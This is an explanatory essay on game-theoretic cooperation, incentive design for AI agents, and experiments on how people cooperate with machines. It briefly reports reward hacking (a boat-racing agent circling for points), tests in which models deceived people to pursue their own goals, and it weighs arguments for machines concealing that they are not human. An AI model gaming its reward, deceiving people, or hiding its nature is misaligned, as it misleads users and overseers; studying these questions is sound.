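Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. When δ is 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting is worth 7. When δ is 0.3, cooperating is worth about 2.9 and defecting about 3.4. The threat of defection is credible because, once both players defect, neither gains by being the only one to cooperate.

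The same reasoning works for the public goods game. If all four players contribute until someone keeps her tokens, a contributor earns 16 per round, while a free rider earns 22 once and 10 from then on. Contributing is at least as good as free riding when 16 ≥ 22 − 12δ, which again requires a δ of at least 1/2. The players also have to notice when someone holds back. Under grim trigger, a single mistake ends cooperation for good, so players who make mistakes need a more forgiving strategy.

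The folk theorem extends this far beyond full cooperation. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, some equilibrium of the repeated game yields any average payoffs that they could produce together and that give each player more than the others could hold her down to. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can always secure 1 per round by defecting. Suppose the first player defects in every third round while the second always cooperates. The first averages 2.33 and the second 1.33. This is unfair to the second player, but if she is patient she will accept it rather than trigger permanent defection. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are.

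The folk theorem shows that selfish agents can cooperate, but it doesn't predict whether they will, or on what terms. Knowing the payoffs, and that the agents are rational and patient, isn't enough to tell which equilibrium they will reach. That depends on something outside the theory, such as a convention, a conversation, or a shared idea of what is fair.

### Three ways to divide a gain

Suppose two companies can share a project in three ways, worth (12, 3), (8, 5) or (6, 6) to the first and second company. If they fail to agree, both get 0. All three agreements are Pareto-efficient, because moving from one to another always makes one company worse off.

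| Agreement | Sum | Product | Payoff of the worse-off company |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3) | **15** | 36 | 3 |
| (8, 5) | 13 | **40** | 5 |
| (6, 6) | 12 | 36 | **6** |

A utilitarian chooses the first agreement because it has the largest sum of the two parties' gains over disagreement. The mathematician John Nash proposed maximizing the product of these gains, which selects the second agreement. An egalitarian chooses the third because it is best for whoever ends up worse off.

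The sum and the egalitarian standard both require a common unit for the two sides' payoffs. This is easy for profits in dollars but not for people's satisfaction. If the second company's payoffs were in units a quarter of the size, the agreements would be (12, 12), (8, 20) and (6, 24). The third agreement would now have the largest sum, and the first would be best by the egalitarian standard. The second would still have the largest product, because rescaling one side's payoffs multiplies every product by the same number.

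Nash's standard also has an odd feature: it can leave one company worse off even though no agreement has become worse for anyone. Suppose the first agreement improves for the first company, from 12 to 14, and nothing else changes. Its product rises to 42, so the standard now selects it, and the second company drops from 5 to 3. Economists have catalogued the properties of such standards for decades without finding one that has all the attractive properties.

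### Agents with different standards of fairness

If the first company's negotiator insists on (12, 3) and the second's insists on (6, 6), both companies get nothing, even though each negotiator can defend its demand as fair. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call this normative disagreement. They expect it when different organisations train agents separately and the agents first meet after deployment.

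One study compared games with one obvious way to cooperate, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a simple game of collecting coins, with two games that had several. One of these was a repeated version of "Bach or Stravinsky", in which two players want to attend the same concert but disagree about the composer. If both chose Bach, the first player got 4 and the second got 1. If both chose Stravinsky, each got 2, and if they went to different concerts, neither got anything. Bach gives the larger total, Stravinsky gives more to the worse-off player, and tossing a coin between the two gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the largest product.

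In the other bargaining game, two agents moved around a grid with two kinds of coins. They had to collect the first kind together, and it benefited one agent more than the other. Each coin of the second kind was available to only one of the agents. Their combined payoff was highest if they always took the shared coins, but the payoffs were more equal if the disadvantaged agent sometimes took a coin of her own.

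Stastny and colleagues trained some of their agents to play a form of tit-for-tat. Each of these agents learned one policy that did best by a given standard and another that punished its partner, and it switched to punishment when the partner seemed to defect. For some of these agents the standard was the sum of payoffs, and for others it was that sum minus a penalty for inequality. The researchers then tested the agents in cross-play.

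In the games with one obvious form of cooperation, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse when they shared a standard and much worse when they didn't. The table shows results for tit-for-tat agents in the bargaining version of the coin game. A score of 0 means cooperation failed, and 1 means the outcome was the best possible by at least one of the standards.

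| Standard of the agent in one role | Partner maximises the sum | Partner penalises inequality | Partner accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Penalises inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with different standards scored 0.12 in one arrangement of roles but 0.92 in the other. A plausible explanation is that they clash only if each agent's standard favours its own side. If the first company's negotiator proposed (6, 6) and the second's proposed (12, 3), they would still disagree about fairness, but each would be happy to accept the other's offer.

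The tit-for-tat agents in the coin game sometimes punished a partner for cheating when it was only following a different standard. To prevent this, Stastny and colleagues gave some agents a list of acceptable standards. When such an agent finds that its partner is following a different standard, it chooses again at random from its list. It punishes only real defection. Making either agent this flexible raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was.

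A flexible agent is at a disadvantage because it ends up following the standard of any partner who refuses to compromise. This gives each company a reason to send a stubborn negotiator, but two stubborn negotiators may end up with nothing. Stastny and colleagues argue that no design can fully remove this tradeoff. Their agents had an easier task than most real negotiators, since each knew the other's payoffs exactly and chose from a short list of standards that the researchers had written.

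### Hidden work and bonuses

Bargainers in these games can see what they are getting, but someone who delegates work often can't. In a principal–agent problem, a principal delegates work to an agent who knows things the principal doesn't and may want something different. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In *moral hazard*, the principal can't see what the agent does, such as how hard an employee works. In *adverse selection*, the principal can't see what the agent is like before hiring her, just as the buyer of a used car can't see its faults.

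Suppose a project has a one-third chance of success if an employee works carelessly and a two-thirds chance if she works carefully. Success is worth 90 to her employer, and careful work costs her 10 in effort. A fixed wage gives her no reason to work carefully. If her employer instead pays a bonus only when the project succeeds, careful work raises her expected pay by a third of the bonus, so she will work carefully if the bonus is at least 30. The employer's expected profit rises from 30 to 40, because he now has a two-thirds chance of keeping 60.

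If a project's owner could see how carefully the worker did her job, he could pay her 10 for her effort and keep 50. Because he can't, he earns 10 less. He could avoid this loss by selling her the project for just under 50, since she would then have every reason to work carefully. But she would need to have the money and be willing to bear the risk of failure.

Choosing the bonus is a simple example of mechanism design, which means choosing rules that lead self-interested people to a desired outcome. The designer can't control people's hidden actions or knowledge, but can decide which outcomes are available and what each person pays or receives.

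Rauba and colleagues argue that the same analysis fits an AI system in which a supervising agent delegates tasks to others. The supervisor usually doesn't see everything a subordinate has read, can't interpret its internal parameters, and may not see its reasoning. They also cite tests in which models deceived people to pursue their own goals. The analogy is useful but imperfect, because an engineer can record an AI agent's messages and rerun its work from the same starting point, which no employer can do with an employee. Checking the agent's work this way still takes a lot of effort, and even a complete record may not show what the agent was trying to achieve.

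### What the contract leaves out

A bonus works only for results that the contract describes. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every situation. Real contracts never do this, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't enforce terms about facts that nobody can verify. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that an AI system's reward function is incomplete for much the same reasons. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle targets collecting points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think designers should expect such gaps instead of treating them as mistakes that better engineering would remove.

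Their main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across a room. After its training, someone puts a vase in its path. The robot is rewarded only for moving boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase. She knows that if she broke it, a court might make her pay, her employer might fire her, other people would think less of her, and she would feel ashamed. Norms and courts in effect add a term to her contract that neither side wrote down.

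Adding a rule about vases to the robot's reward wouldn't solve the general problem. Breaking the vase may be right if the boxes contain medical supplies for injured people, but perhaps not if the vase is sacred to those people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to learn to predict what a community would condemn, and to weigh predicted condemnation against an action. This differs from learning one user's preferences, since a group's norms emerge from how its members respond to one another.

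This makes a good case that a reward function needs outside support, but it doesn't show that norms can supply all of it. The designer still has to decide whose disapproval the robot should count and how much weight to give it. Those decisions are also part of the reward function and can go wrong in the same ways. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield present their proposal as a conjecture and a research programme.

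Economists who study contracts also warn against rewarding whatever is easiest to measure. If teachers earn more when their students do well on standardised tests, they may spend less time on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, a self-driving car's consideration for other drivers is much harder to measure than its speed, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers might reward speed less than they could, to avoid making the car less considerate.

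### Tools for teams of people and AI agents

*Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) applies these ideas to people who manage teams of AI agents. It distinguishes *coordination* (deciding who does what with which resources) from *cooperation* (giving each member a reason to do their part well).

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's first coordination tool divides a budget. Without it, a manager might ask one AI agent to split the money among the others. They suggest that this agent should only estimate how the quality of each task would improve with more spending, and that a conventional algorithm should then find the best division. In an experiment that Talgam-Cohen ran with a colleague, this preserved more of the quality achievable with an unlimited budget than letting the AI agent divide the money directly. The advantage grew as projects became harder and budgets tighter. Splitting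 the work this way makes sense if language models are better at estimating costs than at optimising, as early experiments suggest.

The second tool groups the steps of a job. Suppose AI can do steps 2, 3 and 4 of a five-step process. The company pays for three checks if a person reviews the output after each of these steps, but only one if the AI does all three in a row. The benefit depends on whether the steps that AI can do are next to each other. This benefit can also arrive suddenly, because a small improvement in the AI's reliability may make it worthwhile to run a much longer chain of steps without checks in between.

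To encourage cooperation, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen propose contracts that pay for results. Most AI companies charge by the amount of text processed or by subscription. Charging by the amount of text can reward companies for long-winded answers, while subscriptions can reward them for saving on quality. There is also moral hazard, because customers often can't see whether a company used an expensive model or a cheap one for their task.

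Talgam-Cohen and colleagues calculated a contract that would make a provider choose GPT-4o over two cheaper models. The customer can see the length of an answer for free, and she can pay for a reference answer from another model to judge whether the provider's answer is better. Under the best contract, she pays $0.03 for a long answer without checking it. She checks every short answer and pays $0.47 if it compares well with the reference. This contract was worth 14% more to her than the best simpler alternative, which paid for length alone.

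The calculation used existing data on models that are now old, and it assumed that the provider chooses only the model. A provider that also controlled answer length might ask the cheapest model for short answers and hope to collect $0.47. The experiment shows that checking selectively can save money, but a usable contract would have to withstand providers who try to get around it. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute supported the work, and Microsoft has a stake in how customers pay for AI.

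### Testing the mechanisms on language models

Tewolde and colleagues compared how four kinds of such mechanisms work on language models in four social dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the Trust Game and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, except that the player who named it gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less. Each player therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, and if both reason this way, they end up naming $2.

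The mechanisms work as follows.

- *Repetition*: the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round after each one.
- *Reputation*: players change partners every round but see their new partner's record. In one version they also see the records of the partner's earlier partners.
- *Mediation*: players can let a mediator with a publicly known plan choose for them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, it could cooperate if both players delegate to it and defect if only one does.
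- *Contracts*: players agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a lone defector must pay the other player 2, she ends with 1 instead of 3, and cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other does.

For the last two mechanisms, the models wrote proposals themselves and voted on which to use. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues instructed each model to maximise its own points and tested every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 the payoff if everyone cooperates.

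| Mechanism | Average over all combinations of models | After users switch to more successful models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost always. Their instructions were to maximise their own points in a single round, so this shows that they understood the game, but it is little evidence of whether they are selfish in general.

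Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation, yet average results ranged from 0.23 to 0.80 across the mechanisms. The folk theorem doesn't rule this out, because universal defection remains an equilibrium too. The exact order of the mechanisms is uncertain, since there were only four games and the margins of error for repetition (±0.14) and mediation (±0.08) overlap. The weakness of reputation is clearer, because the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record.

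The models' response to patience was also mixed. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation hardly changed as the chance of another round varied between 70% and 90%. This fits the theory, since these values are all above the threshold of 1/2. Under reputation, however, the models cooperated more when future rounds were less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

The table's last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually abandon models that earn less. Without a mechanism, this process drove out GPT-4o, the most cooperative model. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the same process pushed cooperation close to the maximum. This is encouraging because it suggests that competition need not destroy cooperation under good rules. But the simulation only changed how common six fixed models were. It didn't retrain them or let anyone build an agent to exploit the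 rules.

Payoffs were also divided unevenly, despite the high averages. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues say that Claude was sometimes too nice to models that defected. A mechanism can therefore recover most of the possible gains without answering the question of the two companies and their three agreements.

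### Do incentives work on AI agents?

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the goal in an AI agent's reward function is never quite the one the designer had in mind, and that any difference creates a conflict of interest like the one between employer and employee. This is their reply to an objection they raise themselves, that AI agents don't need incentives. A bonus motivates an employee because she wants money for her own purposes, but an AI agent wants whatever its training has led it to pursue and may have nothing to lose, so it could seem that a designer can give it the right goal directly.

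That reply explains why agents may need incentives, but not whether incentives will work on them. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, review experiments in which language models chose much as textbook economic agents would. They still caution against simply putting AI agents into existing economic models. Other experiments suggest that language models' preferences may not be stable, and researchers know little about how these models form and revise beliefs. When many agents interact, even small departures from human behaviour can lead to a very different equilibrium. Hadfield and Koh also cite low scores on tests of economic reasoning, but these come from 2024 models and tell us less about current ones. Not knowing an agent's goals is a more lasting problem, because an agent can reason perfectly about incentives and still not care about the reward on offer.

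People can also choose an AI agent's preferences to gain an advantage. Economists have long known that it can help to send a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than you are. This has limits with a human negotiator, but a company could train an agent to regard anything below 12 as worthless. If its rival trains an agent to reject anything below 6, the two agents will not agree on any of the three divisions. Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom in which such choices destroy the gains from bargaining.

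Other differences between AI agents and people could make cooperation easier. Two programs may be able to read each other's code before they act. If each cooperates only if the other's code is identical to its own, cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. But contracts may be harder to use. Payments between people work because nearly everyone values money, while an agent trained to serve as many customers as possible has no obvious use for it.

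Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen are more optimistic about the standard theory. They call modeling AI agents as rational "future-proof" because they expect the assumption to fit better as the agents improve. They also argue that agents are likely to weigh payment against cost, since the companies behind them do. As preliminary evidence, they cite a decline in the performance of the programming tool Claude Code after Anthropic changed how much effort the tool puts into each task. This shows a company adjusting its product's costs, as economists would expect, but not that the model itself responds to money.

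*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, argues that fines and other legal consequences can influence an AI agent even if its training never covered them. The agent only has to learn of the consequence and find that it helps or hinders its goals. For example, an agent that needs a bank account to finish a task has a reason to avoid a fine that would empty the account. The same fine would not deter an agent whose goal doesn't depend on the account.

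For now, the case for incentives is stronger for the companies that build and use AI agents than for the agents themselves, since companies clearly care about money and can retrain or replace an agent that costs them too much. *CoopEval* can't show whether agents would respond to incentives on their own, because its instructions specified which payoffs they should care about. A better test would be to give agents an ordinary task without such an instruction, attach a fine or a bonus to part of it, and check whether their behaviour changes.

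## How do people treat a machine as a partner?

Economists can calculate what a selfish player would do, but people often cooperate when a selfish player wouldn't. Psychologists study the mental habits behind this, and many have replaced one player with a machine to see which habits remain. In most of these experiments, people still cooperate with the machine, but less than with other people. This drop in cooperation when people believe their partner is a machine is called the *machine penalty*. Recent experiments have found some settings where it disappears and others where it costs people money.

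### The psychology of cooperation

People work out what others believe and intend, which psychologists call mentalizing. A player who sees someone keep her tokens instead of contributing them can ask whether she was greedy, misunderstood the rules, or feared nobody else would contribute. People seem to do less of this with machines. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* reviews brain-imaging studies in which the medial prefrontal cortex, an area that other research links to mentalizing, was active when people played rock-paper-scissors with a human but not with a machine. Other studies found a similar difference in the Trust Game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. However, the players knew the algorithm that the rock-paper-scissors machine followed, so they had no hidden intentions to work out. The result may not apply to a chatbot that explains its plans fluently.

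Shared goals matter too. The developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that humans are unusual among apes in forming joint goals. When two people carry a sofa, each expects the other to stay until it is through the door, and to help if her own grip slips. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of joint commitment to machines, arguing that a person can feel part of a team with a machine only if she sees it as pursuing goals, at least to a minimal degree, and feels she is contributing something herself. If they are right, people may not feel they are on a team with a machine that does all the work, even if they find it very useful.

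Most people also reciprocate. In public goods experiments, they tend to contribute more when others do and less when others hold back. This may be partly habit. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, discuss the "social heuristics hypothesis", which holds that cooperation is often an automatic response learned in daily life and carried over to new situations. If so, people may also cooperate with machines automatically, unless something makes them stop and think.

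People are often polite to computers and return favours to them, even though they know they are dealing with machines. But Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) suggest in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that people may expect a machine to cooperate without feeling obliged to cooperate in return.

### What the label costs

A machine may get less cooperation because of how it plays or because of what people think it is. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment designed to separate the two. The researchers recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. About half played with another person and half with a bot running S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional defection and punishes prolonged defection.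 The researchers told roughly half the people in each group the truth about their partner, and told the rest the opposite.

Averaged over whether the partner was labelled a human or a bot, people cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% of the time with humans. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot. When a bot passed as human, its partner's cooperation stayed roughly constant over the 50 rounds, while cooperation between people declined. A bot that was accurately labelled did worse than a human partner for most of the game, and caught up only because cooperation between people had declined.

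People also cooperated less with human partners whom the researchers had labelled as bots, so the bot's way of playing can't be the only cause, though it may have reduced cooperation further. S++ lowers its target payoff when its partner defects, and with a lower target it is less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The target fell further when people knew they were playing with a bot.

In the first round, the label made no significant difference. In the second and third rounds, people cooperated less with a supposed bot, whatever it had done so far. This suggests that the label mostly affects how people respond to a partner's moves, although the estimate for the first round is too rough to rule out a small initial bias. The researchers told another 190 people, who knew they were playing with a bot, that people do better if they treat the bot as a human, but this group cooperated about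 as much as people who had received no advice.

### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma may defect to exploit her partner or because she fears being exploited. The Trust Game can separate these motives. In the version that Jurgis Karpus and colleagues used in the United States for a 2021 study, the first player could end the game at once, leaving both players with 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player could then choose 70 points each, or 100 for herself and none for the first player. Because she already knew that her partner had cooperated, she had no reason to fear exploitation.

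In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in Japan with translated instructions and compared 600 participants there with the 604 from the American study. Each person played one round of either the Trust Game or the Prisoner's Dilemma for real money, and knew whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as people in the same role had. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

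| Game and role | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Game, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust Game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

American first players trusted the AI as readily as they trusted people, but American second players repaid an AI's trust less than half as often as a person's. Karpus and colleagues call this algorithm exploitation. They did not find it in Japan, where the ten-point gap between how often second players repaid people and AIs was not statistically significant.

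After the game, participants rated their feelings from 0 to 6. Among those who had exploited an AI, Americans reported an average guilt of 0.7 and Japanese participants 2.5. Japanese participants felt much the same about exploiting an AI as about exploiting a person, while Americans felt bad only about exploiting people.

These results don't rule out a moderate penalty in Japan, because the sample was small. There is better evidence that the penalty is smaller there than in the United States. The difference was significant for second players in the Trust Game, though not in the Prisoner's Dilemma alone. The reason for the difference is less clear. A popular explanation is that Buddhist and animist traditions make people in Japan more caring towards objects, but Karpus and colleagues also cite a review of 50 studies suggesting that people in Japan view robots less favourably than people in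 several Western countries do. Neither experiment tested the effect of religion or tradition directly, and both took place before chatbots became widely used.

### Rewards, punishments and mixed groups

Most early experiments paired one person with one machine. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, studied groups of four playing 20 rounds of the public goods game with the usual multiplier of 1.6. All of the nearly 2,000 participants played only with other people, but in some groups the researchers told each participant that her three partners were machines. Any difference in contributions therefore had to come from what participants believed and how those beliefs affected the group over time.

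| What players could do between rounds | Machine penalty in tokens (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Also pay to reward others | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Also pay to punish others | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Also pay to reward or punish others | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions, but the penalty disappeared only when players had both. Players used only 2% to 4% of their opportunities to punish, and Makovi and colleagues suggest the threat was enough. When only rewards were available, players who believed their partners were machines tended to contribute less after receiving two or three rewards, as if testing whether a smaller contribution would still earn them. They stopped doing this when punishment was possible. The researchers found this pattern after looking at the data, so it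 needs a separate test.

The gap closed partly because combining rewards and punishments did not raise contributions from people who believed their partners were human. They contributed about 1 token less than with rewards or punishments alone, a difference that could be due to chance. People who believed their partners were machines contributed 1.8 tokens more. Offering both tools therefore makes sense if the goal is for people to treat humans and machines equally, but there is little reason to do so if the goal is the most cooperation in a mostly human group.

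The researchers also told some participants that only one or two of their partners were machines. These groups contributed as much as groups who believed everyone was human. Mutzner and colleagues found the same in an experiment designed for mixed groups. Each group of three people and one bot played ten rounds, with 100 tokens per player per round and a multiplier of 1.5. The researchers labelled the bot as human in some groups and as AI in others. The bot always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's previous average. After each round, participants saw the group's total but not individual contributions.

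In the final sample of 236 people, average contributions differed by only 0.4 tokens between the two labels. An equivalence test ruled out an effect of more than 5 tokens in either direction. Participants gave more if they or the others had given more in the previous round. The label also had no detectable effect on what they considered socially appropriate or on their choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma afterwards. About 19% doubted what the researchers had told them about the group, but excluding these participants did not change the main result.

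Contributions also hardly differed between groups whose bot gave everything and groups whose bot gave nothing. If people didn't noticeably respond to such a large difference in the bot's behaviour, it isn't surprising that they didn't respond to its label either. They also couldn't give the AI less without giving two other people less, because each token in the pot returns 0.375 to every player. Mutzner and colleagues limit their conclusion to anonymous groups where members see only the total.

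### Bargaining with an AI label

People can single out a machine when they divide money. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had groups of three divide 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. All 2,234 participants in the analysis were human, but the researchers gave some of them an AI label that only their opponents could see. Everyone knew that a randomly selected round would determine their bonus.

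In mixed groups, players with an AI label earned about £0.73 per round, about 18% less than the £0.88 earned by players with a human label. The gap began with the opening offers. Players with a human label who faced one opponent with each label offered an average of 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. Players with an AI label, who didn't know they had one, made a similar distinction.

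Exclusion explained only part of the gap. Supposed AIs took part in 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for supposed humans. According to a breakdown by Godazgar and colleagues, about 71% of the gap came from smaller payoffs in agreements that included the AI. The gap remained even when all three players signed.

A human majority didn't protect the supposed AI here. The gap was £0.22 when two of the three players had human labels and £0.12 when only one did. Mutzner and colleagues had suggested that human peers might buffer against the machine penalty. The bargaining results better fit the explanation that people discriminate when the rules let them direct money away from a particular partner, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the question. Repeating the public goods game with a way to exclude the AI from the payout could test this explanation.

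### Why do people cooperate less with machines?

People may find machines unpredictable, which could make them cautious in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they have to guess what their partner will do. But unpredictability can't explain what American second players did in the Trust Game, because they already knew that the AI had cooperated. First players, who had something to lose, trusted the AI as much as they trusted people. Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, among Americans who predicted that their partner would cooperate, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with an AI. People can therefore cooperate less with an AI without fearing that it will be erratic, although expectations could still matter in bargaining. Godazgar and colleagues cannot tell whether players offered an AI less because they thought it deserved less or because they thought it would settle for less.

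Another explanation is that a machine has no use for money. In *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023), participants did not think that bots wanted to earn money, but thought that bots were programmed to behave as if they did. This belief gives people a reason to cooperate if they expect the bot to respond, but little reason to be generous. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) tested the role of money directly with 1,198 people. Participants reciprocated substantially more when they knew that a person would receive the machine's earnings than when they knew that nobody would, so this explanation is at least partly right.

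It may not be the whole explanation, because Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the AI was acting on behalf of a human, and this barely helped. The gap was £0.15 per round in these groups and £0.16 in groups told that the AI was independent. The estimate is imprecise, though, and the experiment might not have reliably detected even a halving of the gap. The games also differ. In a bargain, each point for the AI's owner is a point less for someone else, which may leave less room for generosity.

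People may also cooperate less because they believe that machines have no feelings to hurt. The low guilt of American participants fits this explanation. So do brain-imaging results in which an area associated with negative emotion was more active after unfair offers from humans than after unfair offers from machines. But participants reported their guilt after they had chosen, so they may have decided that the AI didn't mind in order to justify taking 100 points from it.

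*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a partner doesn't need to seem capable of feeling. In the experiment, 1,152 people played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, exchanging messages with a new partner before each round. Some played with people and others with language-model agents, and everyone knew which. The researchers instructed the agents to be selfish, cooperative or fair. A fair agent balanced its own interest and the joint interest, giving slightly more weight to its own.

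People cooperated with fair agents about as much as with other people, but significantly less with selfish agents and cooperative ones. They rated all three kinds as less able to feel than humans, so people don't have to believe a machine has feelings to cooperate with it as much as they would with a person. Fair agents occasionally broke their promises, but the cooperative agents almost always cooperated and kept theirs, so people could exploit them without much risk.

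The penalty didn't completely disappear in this experiment. People agreed to cooperate more often with fair agents than with other people, but they also broke more of those agreements, so the overall cooperation rates were about the same. Communication could explain part of the improvement over earlier bots, but the comparison between agents shows that good communication wasn't enough, because people rated the cooperative agents' messages even more highly than the fair agents' messages.

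A fourth explanation is that people see machines as outside the norms that govern how they treat each other. Wang and colleagues asked participants to estimate how often others in the same situation had cooperated, and paid them for accuracy. These estimates were more strongly related to how much a participant cooperated than any other measure in the study. They were highest among people who had played with fair agents. The trust study by Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues similarly links trust in mixed groups to how much people think others agree about the norms.

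Norms would also help explain why Americans and Japanese treated the same AI differently, since it has no feelings or use for money in either country. Of the four explanations, this one fits the widest range of results, but it has been tested least directly. Participants gave their estimates after playing, so those who had cooperated may have assumed that others were like them. A better experiment would truthfully tell a random half of the participants that most people cooperate with this machine, and check whether they cooperate more than the other half. The explanations can also be true together. For example, people might exempt machines from a norm because they think machines can't be hurt.

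### Should a machine say what it is?

This creates a problem for anyone who designs a machine to deal with the public, because telling people that it is a machine may make them cooperate less, but hiding the fact deceives them. The problem became well known when Google presented Duplex, an automated assistant that could book a restaurant table by phone and said "um" like a person. Critics called this deceitful, and some demanded that machines identify themselves at the start of every conversation.

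Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a machine can't usefully ask someone for permission to pretend to be human, because the question reveals that it's a machine. People would have to agree on a general policy in advance. The researchers think people might accept such a policy if they valued smoother cooperation enough, and compare it to orchestras holding auditions behind a screen. Juries accept not seeing the musicians because this helps them choose better ones.

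Another argument for concealment is that disclosure may harm users. Suppose someone sends an AI agent to negotiate because she speaks the language badly. If the results of Godazgar and colleagues carry over, labeling the agent as an AI could get her a worse deal because of other people's attitudes to machines, even if the agent negotiates as well as a person would.

The comparison with auditions is imperfect, however, because the jury knows about the screen, while someone who takes Duplex for a human doesn't know that anything is hidden. A closer equivalent would be a platform that tells all users that any partner may be a human or a machine, without saying which. Wang and colleagues also ran a version of their experiment that withheld the partner's nature without lying about it, and their main results stayed the same.

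Supporters of disclosure can reply that people are entitled to decide how to treat a machine, even if they then cooperate less. Someone might reasonably be generous to a person who needs the money but not to a company's software. People lose that choice when the software is presented as a person. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues say that the people who deal with machines must make the decision, because anything else would violate their autonomy and dignity. In their experiment, people who cooperated more tended to earn more, but this needn't hold for a bot built to exploit its partners.

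Concealment could also harm people who don't use machines. In experiments by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues and by Makovi and colleagues, people cooperated less with humans they wrongly believed were machines. If machines routinely pass as human, people will have more reason to suspect that anyone might be a machine, and honest humans may receive less cooperation as a result.

The dilemma is also less severe if disclosure doesn't have to reduce cooperation so much. Fair agents labeled as machines achieved human levels of cooperation, and combining rewards and punishments closed the gap in groups. Disclosure might even help in some situations. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to give negative feedback to a bot because they don't have to worry about embarrassing it. Given these alternatives, the ten-point loss from 2019 is a weak argument for deceiving people.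 Bargaining remains the hardest case, because neither ten rounds of experience nor the mention of a human client clearly reduced the gap.

### "What if everybody did that?"

People often have no established norm for dealing with something new, so they have to work out a rule themselves. One way is to ask what would happen if everybody acted the same way. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) argue in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* that people do reason like this. They propose adding this test to two more familiar ones, whether an action causes harm and whether it breaks a rule. Neither of those two easily explains why so many people feel obliged to vote, since a single missing vote almost never changes the result.

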